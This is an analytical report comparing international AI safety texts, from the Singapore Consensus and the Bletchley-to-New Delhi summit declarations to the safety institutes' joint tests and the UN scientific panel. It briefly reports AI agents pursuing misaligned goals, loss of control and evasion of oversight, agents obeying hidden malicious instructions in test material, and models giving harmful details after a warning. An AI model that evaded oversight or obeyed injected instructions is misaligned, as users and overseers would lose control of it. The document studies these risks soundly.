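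Widespread adoption doesn't show that a practice works, either. According to the companion report, OpenAI, Amazon and others have built agents that stop and ask for permission before important actions, but Anthropic and Perplexity warn of approval fatigue, in which users see so many requests that they start to approve them without reading. The report describes its findings as exploratory and suggests giving agents more freedom only as they prove reliable.

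The method also favours problems that developers already know how to handle. The companion report covers agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised, but not agents that work exactly as designed while effectively pursuing a misaligned goal. The main report discusses that danger at length, but researchers are still looking for solutions, so there is little established practice to infer agreement from.

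### Comment and follow-up

Much of the published comment on the Consensus comes from people who helped to produce it. Davies quotes two people on the document, Tegmark and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, both members of the planning committee. Officials from IMDA, one of the organisers, wrote a longer commentary for the OECD's website, *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They praise the document as a practical research agenda but add that Southeast Asia also needs to work on governance questions outside its technical priorities.

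Casper and Mindermann also point out that the contributors wrote in English and came from only some parts of the world. They add that few of the estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI have any part in the discussion.

A workshop in Singapore after the first edition was one attempt to hear from more people. In their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub asked what was working, what was missing and what needed to change. They welcomed ethicists, policy specialists and people who had never read the document, and 38 people had signed up. The programme included small groups on overlooked topics and a "priority mapping" session on what the next edition should emphasise. That session came closer to ranking than anything in the document's own procedure.

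The workshop was not fully independent, since IMDA supported it and Concordia AI later supplied two of the writing coordinators for the 2026 edition. Those links should have made it easy to pass suggestions to the writers. But the 2026 account of the process doesn't mention the workshop, so a participant who proposed a missing topic there cannot tell whether the writers considered it.

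## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi: text negotiated by governments

Delegations at an AI summit speak for their governments, unlike contributors to the Singapore Consensus, who speak for themselves. A summit declaration matters mainly because of the states that endorse it. Governments have negotiated one at each of the four summits since 2023. The latest, from New Delhi, has the most endorsers and focuses least on risk.

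### From the host's draft to the final text

The host government drafts the text and sends it to the governments it has invited. Their delegations propose changes and the host circulates new versions until no government that intends to endorse the text still objects. By diplomatic custom, negotiators put square brackets around words they have not yet agreed on. A draft might read "We [recognise / note] the [severe] risks of advanced AI". A government that recognises a risk accepts that it exists, while one that notes it only acknowledges that somebody has raised it. If a delegation cannot accept "severe", the easiest way to remove the brackets is usually to delete the word.

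In a climate approval session, one determined government can hold up a sentence. At an AI summit, a government can bargain over the wording, but if it doesn't get the change it wants, the others can publish the text without its support. It must then endorse or decline the text as a whole.

The timetable for the Paris declaration is public because the European Union had to settle a position among its 27 members. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that on 2 December 2024 the member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate. The Commission brought drafts to their working party on 14, 21 and 31 January, collected written comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened.

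All the member states then voted in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). Citing a lack of detail, Italy added a statement to the minutes that it would decide later whether to join one of the initiatives in the text. Governments could therefore record a reservation within the EU while approving the declaration, but the published declaration has no place for one.

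Outsiders can compare drafts but can rarely tell who asked for a change. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a Paris draft dated 30 January, in which governments "take notes" of discussions on AI governance in international forums. The version in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated on 7 February, said instead that they had "worked towards a mapping" of the field. Four days later, the final text again had governments taking notes of the discussions. Either delegations argued over the sentence until the last moment or somebody circulated an outdated version. Neither draft has brackets or the names of delegations.

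A host can avoid bargaining by publishing a summary in its own name. The UK government did this at Bletchley, publishing the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) alongside the declaration. The host doesn't need other participants to accept the wording of such a summary, but the summary doesn't commit them to anything.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined a year later. These governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named "unintended issues of control", where a system might not do what people intend. They resolved to support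 "an internationally inclusive network" of scientists working on the safety of frontier AI.

Matt Clifford, who represented the British prime minister in the preparations, described some of the bargaining to MPs a week later. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious and that the declaration had to stay "relatively high-level". He would not discuss who had argued for what, but he named subjects that remained difficult, including whether developers should release powerful models openly and whether "safety" should cover only catastrophic risks or also harms such as bias.

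The final text does not mention open-source models. On the meaning of safety, the governments included both sides' concerns. They called fairness, privacy, bias and several other matters "critically important", then described the risks of frontier AI as "especially urgent", so delegations from either side could cite wording they supported.

The most concrete agreement at Bletchley came from a second-day meeting on government testing of new models before release, attended by ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies, but not China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome as a chair's statement, separate from the declaration. Clifford denied that China had objected to testing. He said that Chinese and Western companies serve separate markets, and that such intrusive testing required countries with a history of cooperation on security. A Chinese minister attended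 a parallel session, where all 28 countries agreed to the scientific report that Bengio later chaired.

### Seoul, May 2024

The ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement also issued the Seoul Declaration. In it, according to the UK government, they supported creating AI safety institutes and promised to promote cooperation on safety research. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), annexed to the declaration, covers research in more detail than anything else the summits have produced. It lists possible steps, including sharing information about what models can do, monitoring incidents, and jointly building tests and data sets. The governments also intended to use assessments such as the International AI Safety Report to guide their policies, "where appropriate".

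The governments at Bletchley wanted an "internationally inclusive" research network, but those behind the Seoul statement planned a narrower one "among key partners". China, India and Brazil had endorsed the Bletchley wording but were not party to the Seoul statement.

Ministers from a wider group of governments issued another text the next day. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from "The World and Japan" Database, lists India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among its participants, but again not China. EPC's *The Paris Summit* reports that China attended the Seoul summit but abstained from its commitments on safety institutes, although two Chinese companies signed the separate industry commitments.

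The ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and they hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. They also listed the ability to evade human oversight as a capability that could pose severe risks. This went further than Bletchley, where governments had expressed concern about control but had not said what would count as too much risk.

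### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit and gave it a much broader agenda, including public-interest AI, work, culture and global governance. The organisers at first had high hopes for the declaration. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) described a December draft that aimed at an international consensus on how to govern AI and provided for a new global forum, to which the network of safety institutes would contribute.

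Those ambitions shrank over the next two months. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, found that by early February the drafts contained less on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. The passage on earlier safety commitments also weakened, from an early version in which governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress" companies made on their voluntary promises to a final version in which they "note" the promises. Mention of the safety institutes' work disappeared, according to Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*.

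The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists 57 states (not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia), as well as international bodies and private organisations such as Hugging Face. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. They welcomed an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories for its effects on jobs. The statement does not mention the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition had come out less than two weeks earlier.

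The signatories also did not mention the thresholds they had promised in Seoul to work out by then, and nobody had to withdraw that promise or explain why it had lapsed.

### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain declined to sign. The American government gave no formal reasons, and the Law Gazette treated Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit as the best guide to them. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. According to a news report reposted in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who was present at the talks said the Americans disliked the language on multilateralism. The declaration names stronger international cooperation on governance as a priority. Transformer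 had predicted that words such as "diversity" and "inclusivity" would put off the Trump administration, which had been in office for three weeks.

In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, a spokesman for the prime minister said Britain had not signed the Paris declaration because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. The spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. Feryal Clark, a minister, later told Parliament that Britain had worked hard with the French on the wording but could not agree to all of it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and work. Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated the spokesman's reasons in a letter that July.

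A person close to the British government reportedly called the wording "too restrictive". That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it was unclear, though a text can be vague about governance and restrictive about something else. None of the official statements quotes a sentence that Britain wanted to change.

The two governments may therefore have refused for nearly opposite reasons. The Americans seem to have wanted less global governance, while the British said they wanted more clarity about it. The list of signatories shows only that neither signed. Britain "agreed with much of" the declaration, in Clark's words, but its refusal applied to the whole text. By contrast, when Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe disagreed with the 2024 safety report, readers could see which passages he objected to and why.

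Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) criticised Britain for staying out, but many safety specialists were more upset by the declaration itself. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the leaked draft consisted of platitudes and contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He thought that Britain should consider declining if the Americans did. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "a wasted opportunity". The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the safety commitments of earlier summits were missing, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025). At the summit itself, discussion of the safety report took place in a back room, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

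The drafts support the charge that governments diluted the text on safety, but they don't show that the Americans caused this. The 30 January draft, completed before the refusals, is almost identical to the final version. Negotiators may have removed the safety material earlier in the hope that the new administration would sign, though it still refused. They may also have shared the view of the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, who had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

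Claire Fernandez of the digital rights group EDRI told Hersey that the summit had ignored the harm AI was already doing to people and the environment. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society welcomed the energy observatory, which safety specialists hardly discussed. The broader agenda included subjects that the Bletchley governments had barely touched, but on energy and jobs it mostly produced a plan to study them.

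### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit and focused it on spreading AI to people who do not yet benefit from it. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the published declaration apart from a few grammatical corrections, so officials had finished negotiating its content at least nine days before the leaders met.

The list of endorsers took longer to settle. During the summit, India's technology minister expected at least 70, according to TIME. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) counted 86 countries when the declaration came out on 21 February. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) lists 87, and the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90, adding Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The EU and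 a UN agricultural fund also endorsed it. The endorsers include the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, which rarely all support the same document.

These governments agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the basis of public trust, but did not say what might go wrong. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration, and "voluntary" appears ten times. The section on science covers using AI to do research and proposes a network of institutions for that purpose, but it does not cover research on making AI safe.

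*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts references to AI safety in the four declarations and finds 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count is crude, since the six in Paris include the name of the Bletchley summit and two uses of "safe" in lists of desirable qualities, but a more careful count would make the decline look steeper.

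DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that negotiators renamed a planned "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests, the "Trusted AI Commons". The word "inclusivity" is missing from the summit's declaration, although it had been a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address. The consultancy believes that outside pressure softened parts of the text. It also reports that the EU endorsed the declaration but withheld support from some related initiatives that it thought duplicated the UN's work.

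The United States could sign this text without giving up its position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated at the summit that his government opposed any mandate for international AI governance. Brookings (2026) concluded that Washington may support cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding. Governments had called for stronger coordination in international governance in Paris, but in New Delhi they promised to build a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty".

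### Severe harm in the declarations and in the safety report

Every edition of the safety report by Bengio and colleagues covers the possibility of AI escaping human control. For each round of summit texts, the table shows the passage closest to this topic beside the report edition from the same period.

| Summit | What governments wrote | What the scientists wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "unintended issues of control" | May 2024: society might no longer be able to constrain a system, and experts disagree about how plausible that is |
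| Seoul, May 2024 | Thresholds for risk that is "severe absent appropriate mitigations" | May 2024: present systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control |
| Paris, February 2025 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | January 2025: expert opinion ranges from implausible to likely |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | February 2026: systems still lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |

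The governments at Bletchley stated that catastrophic harm was possible but, unlike Bengio's team six months later, did not mention that some experts doubted it. They could do so because the word "potential", like the UN panel's "may", did not commit them to a probability.

After Seoul, the scientists reported that AI systems were getting closer to the capabilities that loss of control would require, while governments stopped mentioning that danger in their declarations. New evidence therefore can't explain the change. Governments' priorities had changed, and so had the hosts and the American administration.

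The New Delhi declaration kept one phrase from Bletchley, "deepening our understanding", but weakened the text around it. In 2023, governments wrote that deepening their understanding of the potential risks and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later wording replaces risks with security aspects, describes the work as important instead of especially urgent, and omits ways to address the risks. Governments could accept it without contradicting anything agreed at Bletchley, and all of the 28 countries on the Bletchley list except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed it.

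The New Delhi declaration's vaguer wording also limits how officials can use it. They cannot tell whether "security aspects" means loss of control, hackers stealing a model or something else. The 2026 safety report, by contrast, describes which capabilities researchers worry about and how they test for them.

However, governments can make commitments that scientists can't. The safety report must not recommend policies, so it could not have included promises to set thresholds or test models before release. The scientists also needed someone to commission the report and pay for the staff. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote that the report fulfilled a mandate from the nations at Bletchley. Britain provided the secretariat. The Bletchley declaration itself contains only a general commitment to a shared scientific understanding of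 the risks. None of the three declarations, from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, specifies a sum of money.

### What states gain by negotiating

The argument for negotiation is that states are more committed to a text they have agreed themselves. Clifford considered it an achievement just that the United States and China agreed on a description of frontier AI and its risks, given how much else divided them. A declaration is also short enough for a minister to read. According to Hersey, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio in Paris that his report was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 of its 400 pages in Chinese.

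Critics can also hold governments to the declarations they have accepted, because governments cannot easily dispute wording they agreed to. The same is true of the climate panel's approved summaries. Transformer attacked the Paris draft largely by quoting what France and others had accepted at Bletchley and in Seoul.

Bargaining among many states tends to remove specifics. Policy researcher Jessica Galissaire told Euronews (2025) that looking for the smallest common denominator "often leads to a very weak statement, or even platitudes". The Seoul texts fit this explanation, since a small group of like-minded countries produced the most detailed plan for research. But the number of countries isn't the only factor. Bletchley brought together 28 countries, including rivals, and its declaration has the strongest language on catastrophic harm of the four. The British hosts wanted a text about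 safety and the Indian hosts wanted one about access, and in both cases the other governments mostly went along.

Ninety governments signed the New Delhi declaration, but it contains little that any of them could breach. The political value of a signature therefore depends on what the text contains.

Leaders sometimes agree on more in conversation than they are willing to write down. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after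 the talks included that agreement.

If Bessent's account is right, the two presidents went well beyond the New Delhi declaration, which both their governments had endorsed nine months earlier and which doesn't mention human control. They would also have discussed military AI, which the Paris signatories had excluded in a footnote limiting their text to civil uses. But without agreed wording, neither government has defined what "involved" means. The word could cover both an officer who approves each strike and one who switches on a system that then chooses its own targets.

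## Joint documents of the government AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes of nine countries and the European Union formed a network in November 2024. Technical staff write its joint documents, which are published in the name of the institutes or the whole network, so they fall between a summit declaration and a scientific report. The institutes also test AI models together, and their test reports give figures for how far results and judgements differed. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the Singapore Consensus does this.

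### Founding, members and a new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes builds on the statement on safety research that ten countries and the EU issued in Seoul, but its membership is slightly different. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and were potential members. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the US government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place instead. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) lists Kenya alongside Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China, India and Brazil are not members.

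The United States became the first chair. The American standards agency NIST (2024) announced in a fact sheet on the launch that the members would discuss governance and structure at their first meeting, in San Francisco. The members have published no rules from that meeting, and no public document sets out who drafts a joint text, how the members approve it or what happens when one objects.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the institutes renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, cite a draft document that called it a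 "re-focus". Neither explanation accounts for dropping the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network. The country is not listed as a participant in either of the joint tests the network published in 2025, but it hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". The mission statement that all ten members adopted in 2024 was about minimising harm and sharing the benefits of AI.

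### The texts from San Francisco

In the mission statement, the members planned to work on research, testing, shared guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of other countries. Each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could do very little and still comply. All ten members agreed to the statement, according to NIST, but its drafter is unknown.

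According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the EU's AI Office coordinated the text of the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) with the UK, and the whole International Network of AI Safety Institutes then endorsed it at the San Francisco meeting. The members agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. "Actionable" means the result should help someone choose a proportionate safety measure, perhaps by comparing the risk with a threshold set in advance.

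These are qualities of a good assessment, and the members could accept them without agreeing on any particular risk. The statement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it contains no thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had promised six months earlier to work on thresholds for severe risk. It also lets members "retain flexibility" to adapt any assessment or any trade-off between risks and benefits. If two institutes found that a model helps a novice with half the steps in making a toxin, their governments would both be following the statement even if one considered this intolerable and the other accepted it because the model also helps chemists.

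In San Francisco, the network also announced a joint research agenda on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound. The agenda's priorities were to find out how robust existing methods of labelling this content are, to explore new methods, and to develop safeguards against harmful material. The harms listed included sexual images of children, fraud and impersonation, which governments already treat as crimes.

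Unlike the summit declarations, this agenda came with funding. Three governments, two foundations and an industry-backed fund committed over $11 million. That total appears to count only the first year of South Korea's four-year pledge, and the American share of $3.8 million was for AI projects in developing countries, including work on synthetic content. The agenda is much narrower than the Singapore Consensus, which probably made it easier to fund.

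### One model, three scores

The network has published three joint tests.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, June 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four, unnamed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Requests involving crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to bypass safeguards, in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking puzzles |
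| Institutes running the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Main source of differences | Software settings and prompts | What makes an answer acceptable | Whether a task is malicious |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in which three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The staff shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and to the way their software extracted the final number from the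 text. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The reading test produced a wider gap. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States on a scale that rewards answers for containing the right words and no wrong ones. The American staff had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams had kept theirs basic. Nobody could correct the gap because no team had made a mistake. The American method came closer to measuring the best the model could do, while the others measured what it did with little help.

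The institutes published all three scores and suggested reporting a range of results across different prompting methods. A range is sensible for research, but it doesn't help much with thresholds. If a government had decided to act on any model that scored above 80, only the American result would have led it to act.

### Judging harm

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests and used a third AI model to judge the answers. Human annotators at the participating institutes then judged the same answers in languages they knew, and their judgments counted where they differed from the model's.

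The human annotators and the AI judge disagreed most on Japanese, in 18.9% of cases. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the annotators found 81 unacceptable, and the AI judge missed 40 of them. It never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted. Most of the missed answers opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, and the AI judge accepted them because of the warning. In one example, someone had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether they could test its DNA.

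The annotators also disagreed with each other and with their instructions. When a model explained how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, the English annotator found the answer too vague to act on, but the French annotator found a similar answer in French specific enough to be unacceptable. South Korea's reviewers often disagreed, and one changed their mind after rereading an answer. The Korean institute concluded that a yes-or-no choice was too crude.

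Canada's institute questioned the shared guidelines. A model had given useful details on how to make a fake video of a public figure, along with a warning. Canada's Cantonese annotator marked the answer acceptable, as the guidelines required, but found the rule "questionable". Vij and colleagues treat accepting a harmful answer because of a warning as a typical error by the AI judge, but here the guidelines required a person to do it. Canada also pointed out that one test request involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. A request that counts as misuse in one country can therefore be harmless in another.

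Vij and colleagues report that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers rather than from the annotators, which they find encouraging. The figure may be too high, though, because most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and disagreement between annotators can't be detected when there is only one.

The third exercise tested AI agents, and the network released it at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human annotators and the two AI judges disagreed in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Institutes also disagreed about some of the tasks, asking whether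 an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. An agent passes a legitimate task by completing it and a malicious one only by refusing.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) summarises the later joint test by Singapore and South Korea. The test used only everyday tasks, which avoided most arguments about a user's intentions.

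A result that everyone accepts can still be hard to interpret. Agents were sometimes safer in Farsi than in English when the material contained hidden malicious instructions. Canada's institute suspects the agents were too weak in Farsi to carry out the instructions, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

The hacking puzzles caused no such disputes. An agent solves a puzzle by finding a hidden string of characters, so anyone can check whether it has succeeded. The British, European and Australian staff could concentrate on technical questions, such as whether a larger token budget helped agents and how often faults in the test environment affected results. Doubling the budget made little difference. The instructions for one puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The exercises suggest that institutes can agree on a method more easily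 when a task has a correct answer than when someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, because that decision includes a judgement about risk.

### How the test reports record differences

Institutes wrote their own chapters on the languages they had tested, so readers can see which institute made which objection. They can't do this when the safety report refers to "some experts". The shared chapters are more cautious. France's institute wrote that a single pass rate covering every kind of task was "extremely difficult to interpret". In the joint findings, such a rate "may be challenging to interpret", and the findings still include the overall rates.

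The chapters don't always match. France's chapter gives one model's pass rate in English as 60%, while Canada's gives 57.1%, perhaps because the two institutes treated unclassifiable cases differently. In the hacking section's results, Model E did worse when its output was made more random and Model F was hardly affected, but the concluding advice reverses the two models. A review editor, like those the climate panel uses, might have caught the mistake.

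### Consensus on evaluation in 2026

In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published the network's first list of agreed methods, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It has eight areas of consensus and five open questions. The members agreed, for example, that an evaluation needs a clear objective, that others should be able to repeat it, and that evaluators should report how uncertain their results are, all of which few researchers would dispute. The list has no definition of consensus and no account of how the members reached it. NIST called it a "preliminary consensus" that reflected many of the efforts of CAISI, the American institute, including a draft guide that CAISI had just released for comment.

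The institutes left open whether evaluators should use risk models, which describe how the thing being measured could lead to harm, for instance how skill at finding software flaws could lead to an attack on a hospital. They agreed that evaluators must know what they are testing for, but not that evaluators must connect it to a harm. This is consistent with the idea that methods are easier to agree on than risks, but it is not strong evidence, because the recorded objection was only that some evaluations aren't meant to measure risk.

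When the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they completed their first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It uses the network's new initials, NAAIMES, and names no authors. The UK had promised to lead the work as coordinator, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) mentions only that Australia contributed through its own institute. The guide builds on the American draft and refers readers to it for detail on most subjects, so CAISI had an influence similar to that of the committee that wrote the first Singapore draft.

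The guide addresses the problem behind the three reading scores of 2024. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way. They should also keep the prompt the same when comparing how models respond to it, but they may adapt it to each model when measuring what the model is capable of, provided they use different questions to adapt the prompt and to produce the final result. The members did not have to decide whether the American or the British approach was better, because each suits a different purpose.

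The guide mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, behavioral tendencies, AI agents, and how much a model helps a person carry out a task, so most of the second and third joint tests would fall outside it. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which the mission statement made a priority in 2024. These omissions don't prove that the institutes disagreed, because some of the methods are new and the members may cover them later. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) names agents as the next subject.

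Individual institutes have answered some of the open questions under their own names. Singapore wrote about testing complete systems instead of models alone, and France about what to prioritise when money and time are short. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, favours publishing enough for others to understand and trust the results, while UK AISI adds that it would withhold sensitive material such as data on biological weapons. The other members did not have to approve these posts, so each institute could take a clearer position than in a joint text. None of the three posts settles whether evaluators should use risk models.

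## The United Nations scientific panel: broad consensus among forty members

China, India and Brazil are outside the network of safety institutes, but experts from all three sit on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from 37 countries. They published a preliminary report in July 2026 and, in September, a brief on a single incident. Governments negotiated at length over who could join, but left the members to decide how to reach conclusions and handle disagreements.

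### Negotiating the terms

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel, and governments accepted the idea in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on the panel's terms. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls these negotiations "arduous".

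The wording on nominations, part of the dispute over government influence that Oweke describes, changed between drafts. The UN (2025) draft of June required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by member states and to recommend no more than two people of one nationality. The UN (2025) draft of July dropped the reference to member states and limited the number of people from one institution instead of one country. The negotiators combined these provisions in the final text, which lets governments nominate candidates and applies the limit of two to both nationality and institution.

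The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and keep the disclosures up to date. The resolution bars UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI companies. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm.

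Governments gave themselves no power over the text. The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but don't have to act on them.

### The vote on the members

The Secretary-General's open call ran for five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and drew the 2,600 applications. According to dig.watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 117 states voted for the resulting list of 40 in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

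The United States had asked for the vote and called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Six months earlier, the same administration had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote. A resolution can therefore pass by consensus, in the sense that nobody objects, even when a government thinks the whole project is illegitimate.

Ukraine supported the panel but feared that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. A single vote covered all 40 appointments, so Ukraine could not reject one person and accept the rest. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, took their seats even though their government voted against the appointments, because members do not represent their countries.

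### The two-thirds proposal

While governments were still negotiating, three researchers linked to Oxford proposed a way to give states some power over the report without letting any one of them block it (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). They started from the negotiators' first draft of March 2025, which had two tiers: an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the Assembly and an expert committee of 20 appointed by the Secretary-General.

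Morse and colleagues wanted to turn the advisory committee into a council of 40 member states. The experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless the council changed it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but each amendment to the wording would need the support of two-thirds of the council, or 27 states. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus, but two-thirds would be enough.

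Under this rule, a government that wanted to delete an inconvenient figure would have to persuade 26 others, whereas in the climate panel it can hold up the sentence alone. If it failed, it could still include its objection in the report. Morse and colleagues argued that an annual report leaves no time for negotiation like the climate panel's, and pointed out that the General Assembly already requires a two-thirds majority on its most important questions.

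The rule also has drawbacks. A coalition of 27 states could overrule the experts on a scientific finding, and 14 could withhold approval from the whole report. The footnotes would record governments' objections, so a scientist who disagreed with colleagues would have to rely on another part of the proposal, a norm that the report should include "all credible positions on an issue".

| | Proposal by Morse and colleagues | Resolution 79/325 |
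|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15 to 20, without current ties to industry or government | 40, who must disclose their interests |
| Role of states | A council of 40 states amends and approves the report | The Assembly appoints the members and hears updates |
| Changes to the text | Two-thirds of the council for each amendment | No power for states |
| Dissent | A footnote by any state on the council | No rule |
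| Agreement among experts | Consensus on the annual report, with all credible positions included | No rule |
| Outside advice | Standing councils for industry and civil society | Informal consultation with external experts |

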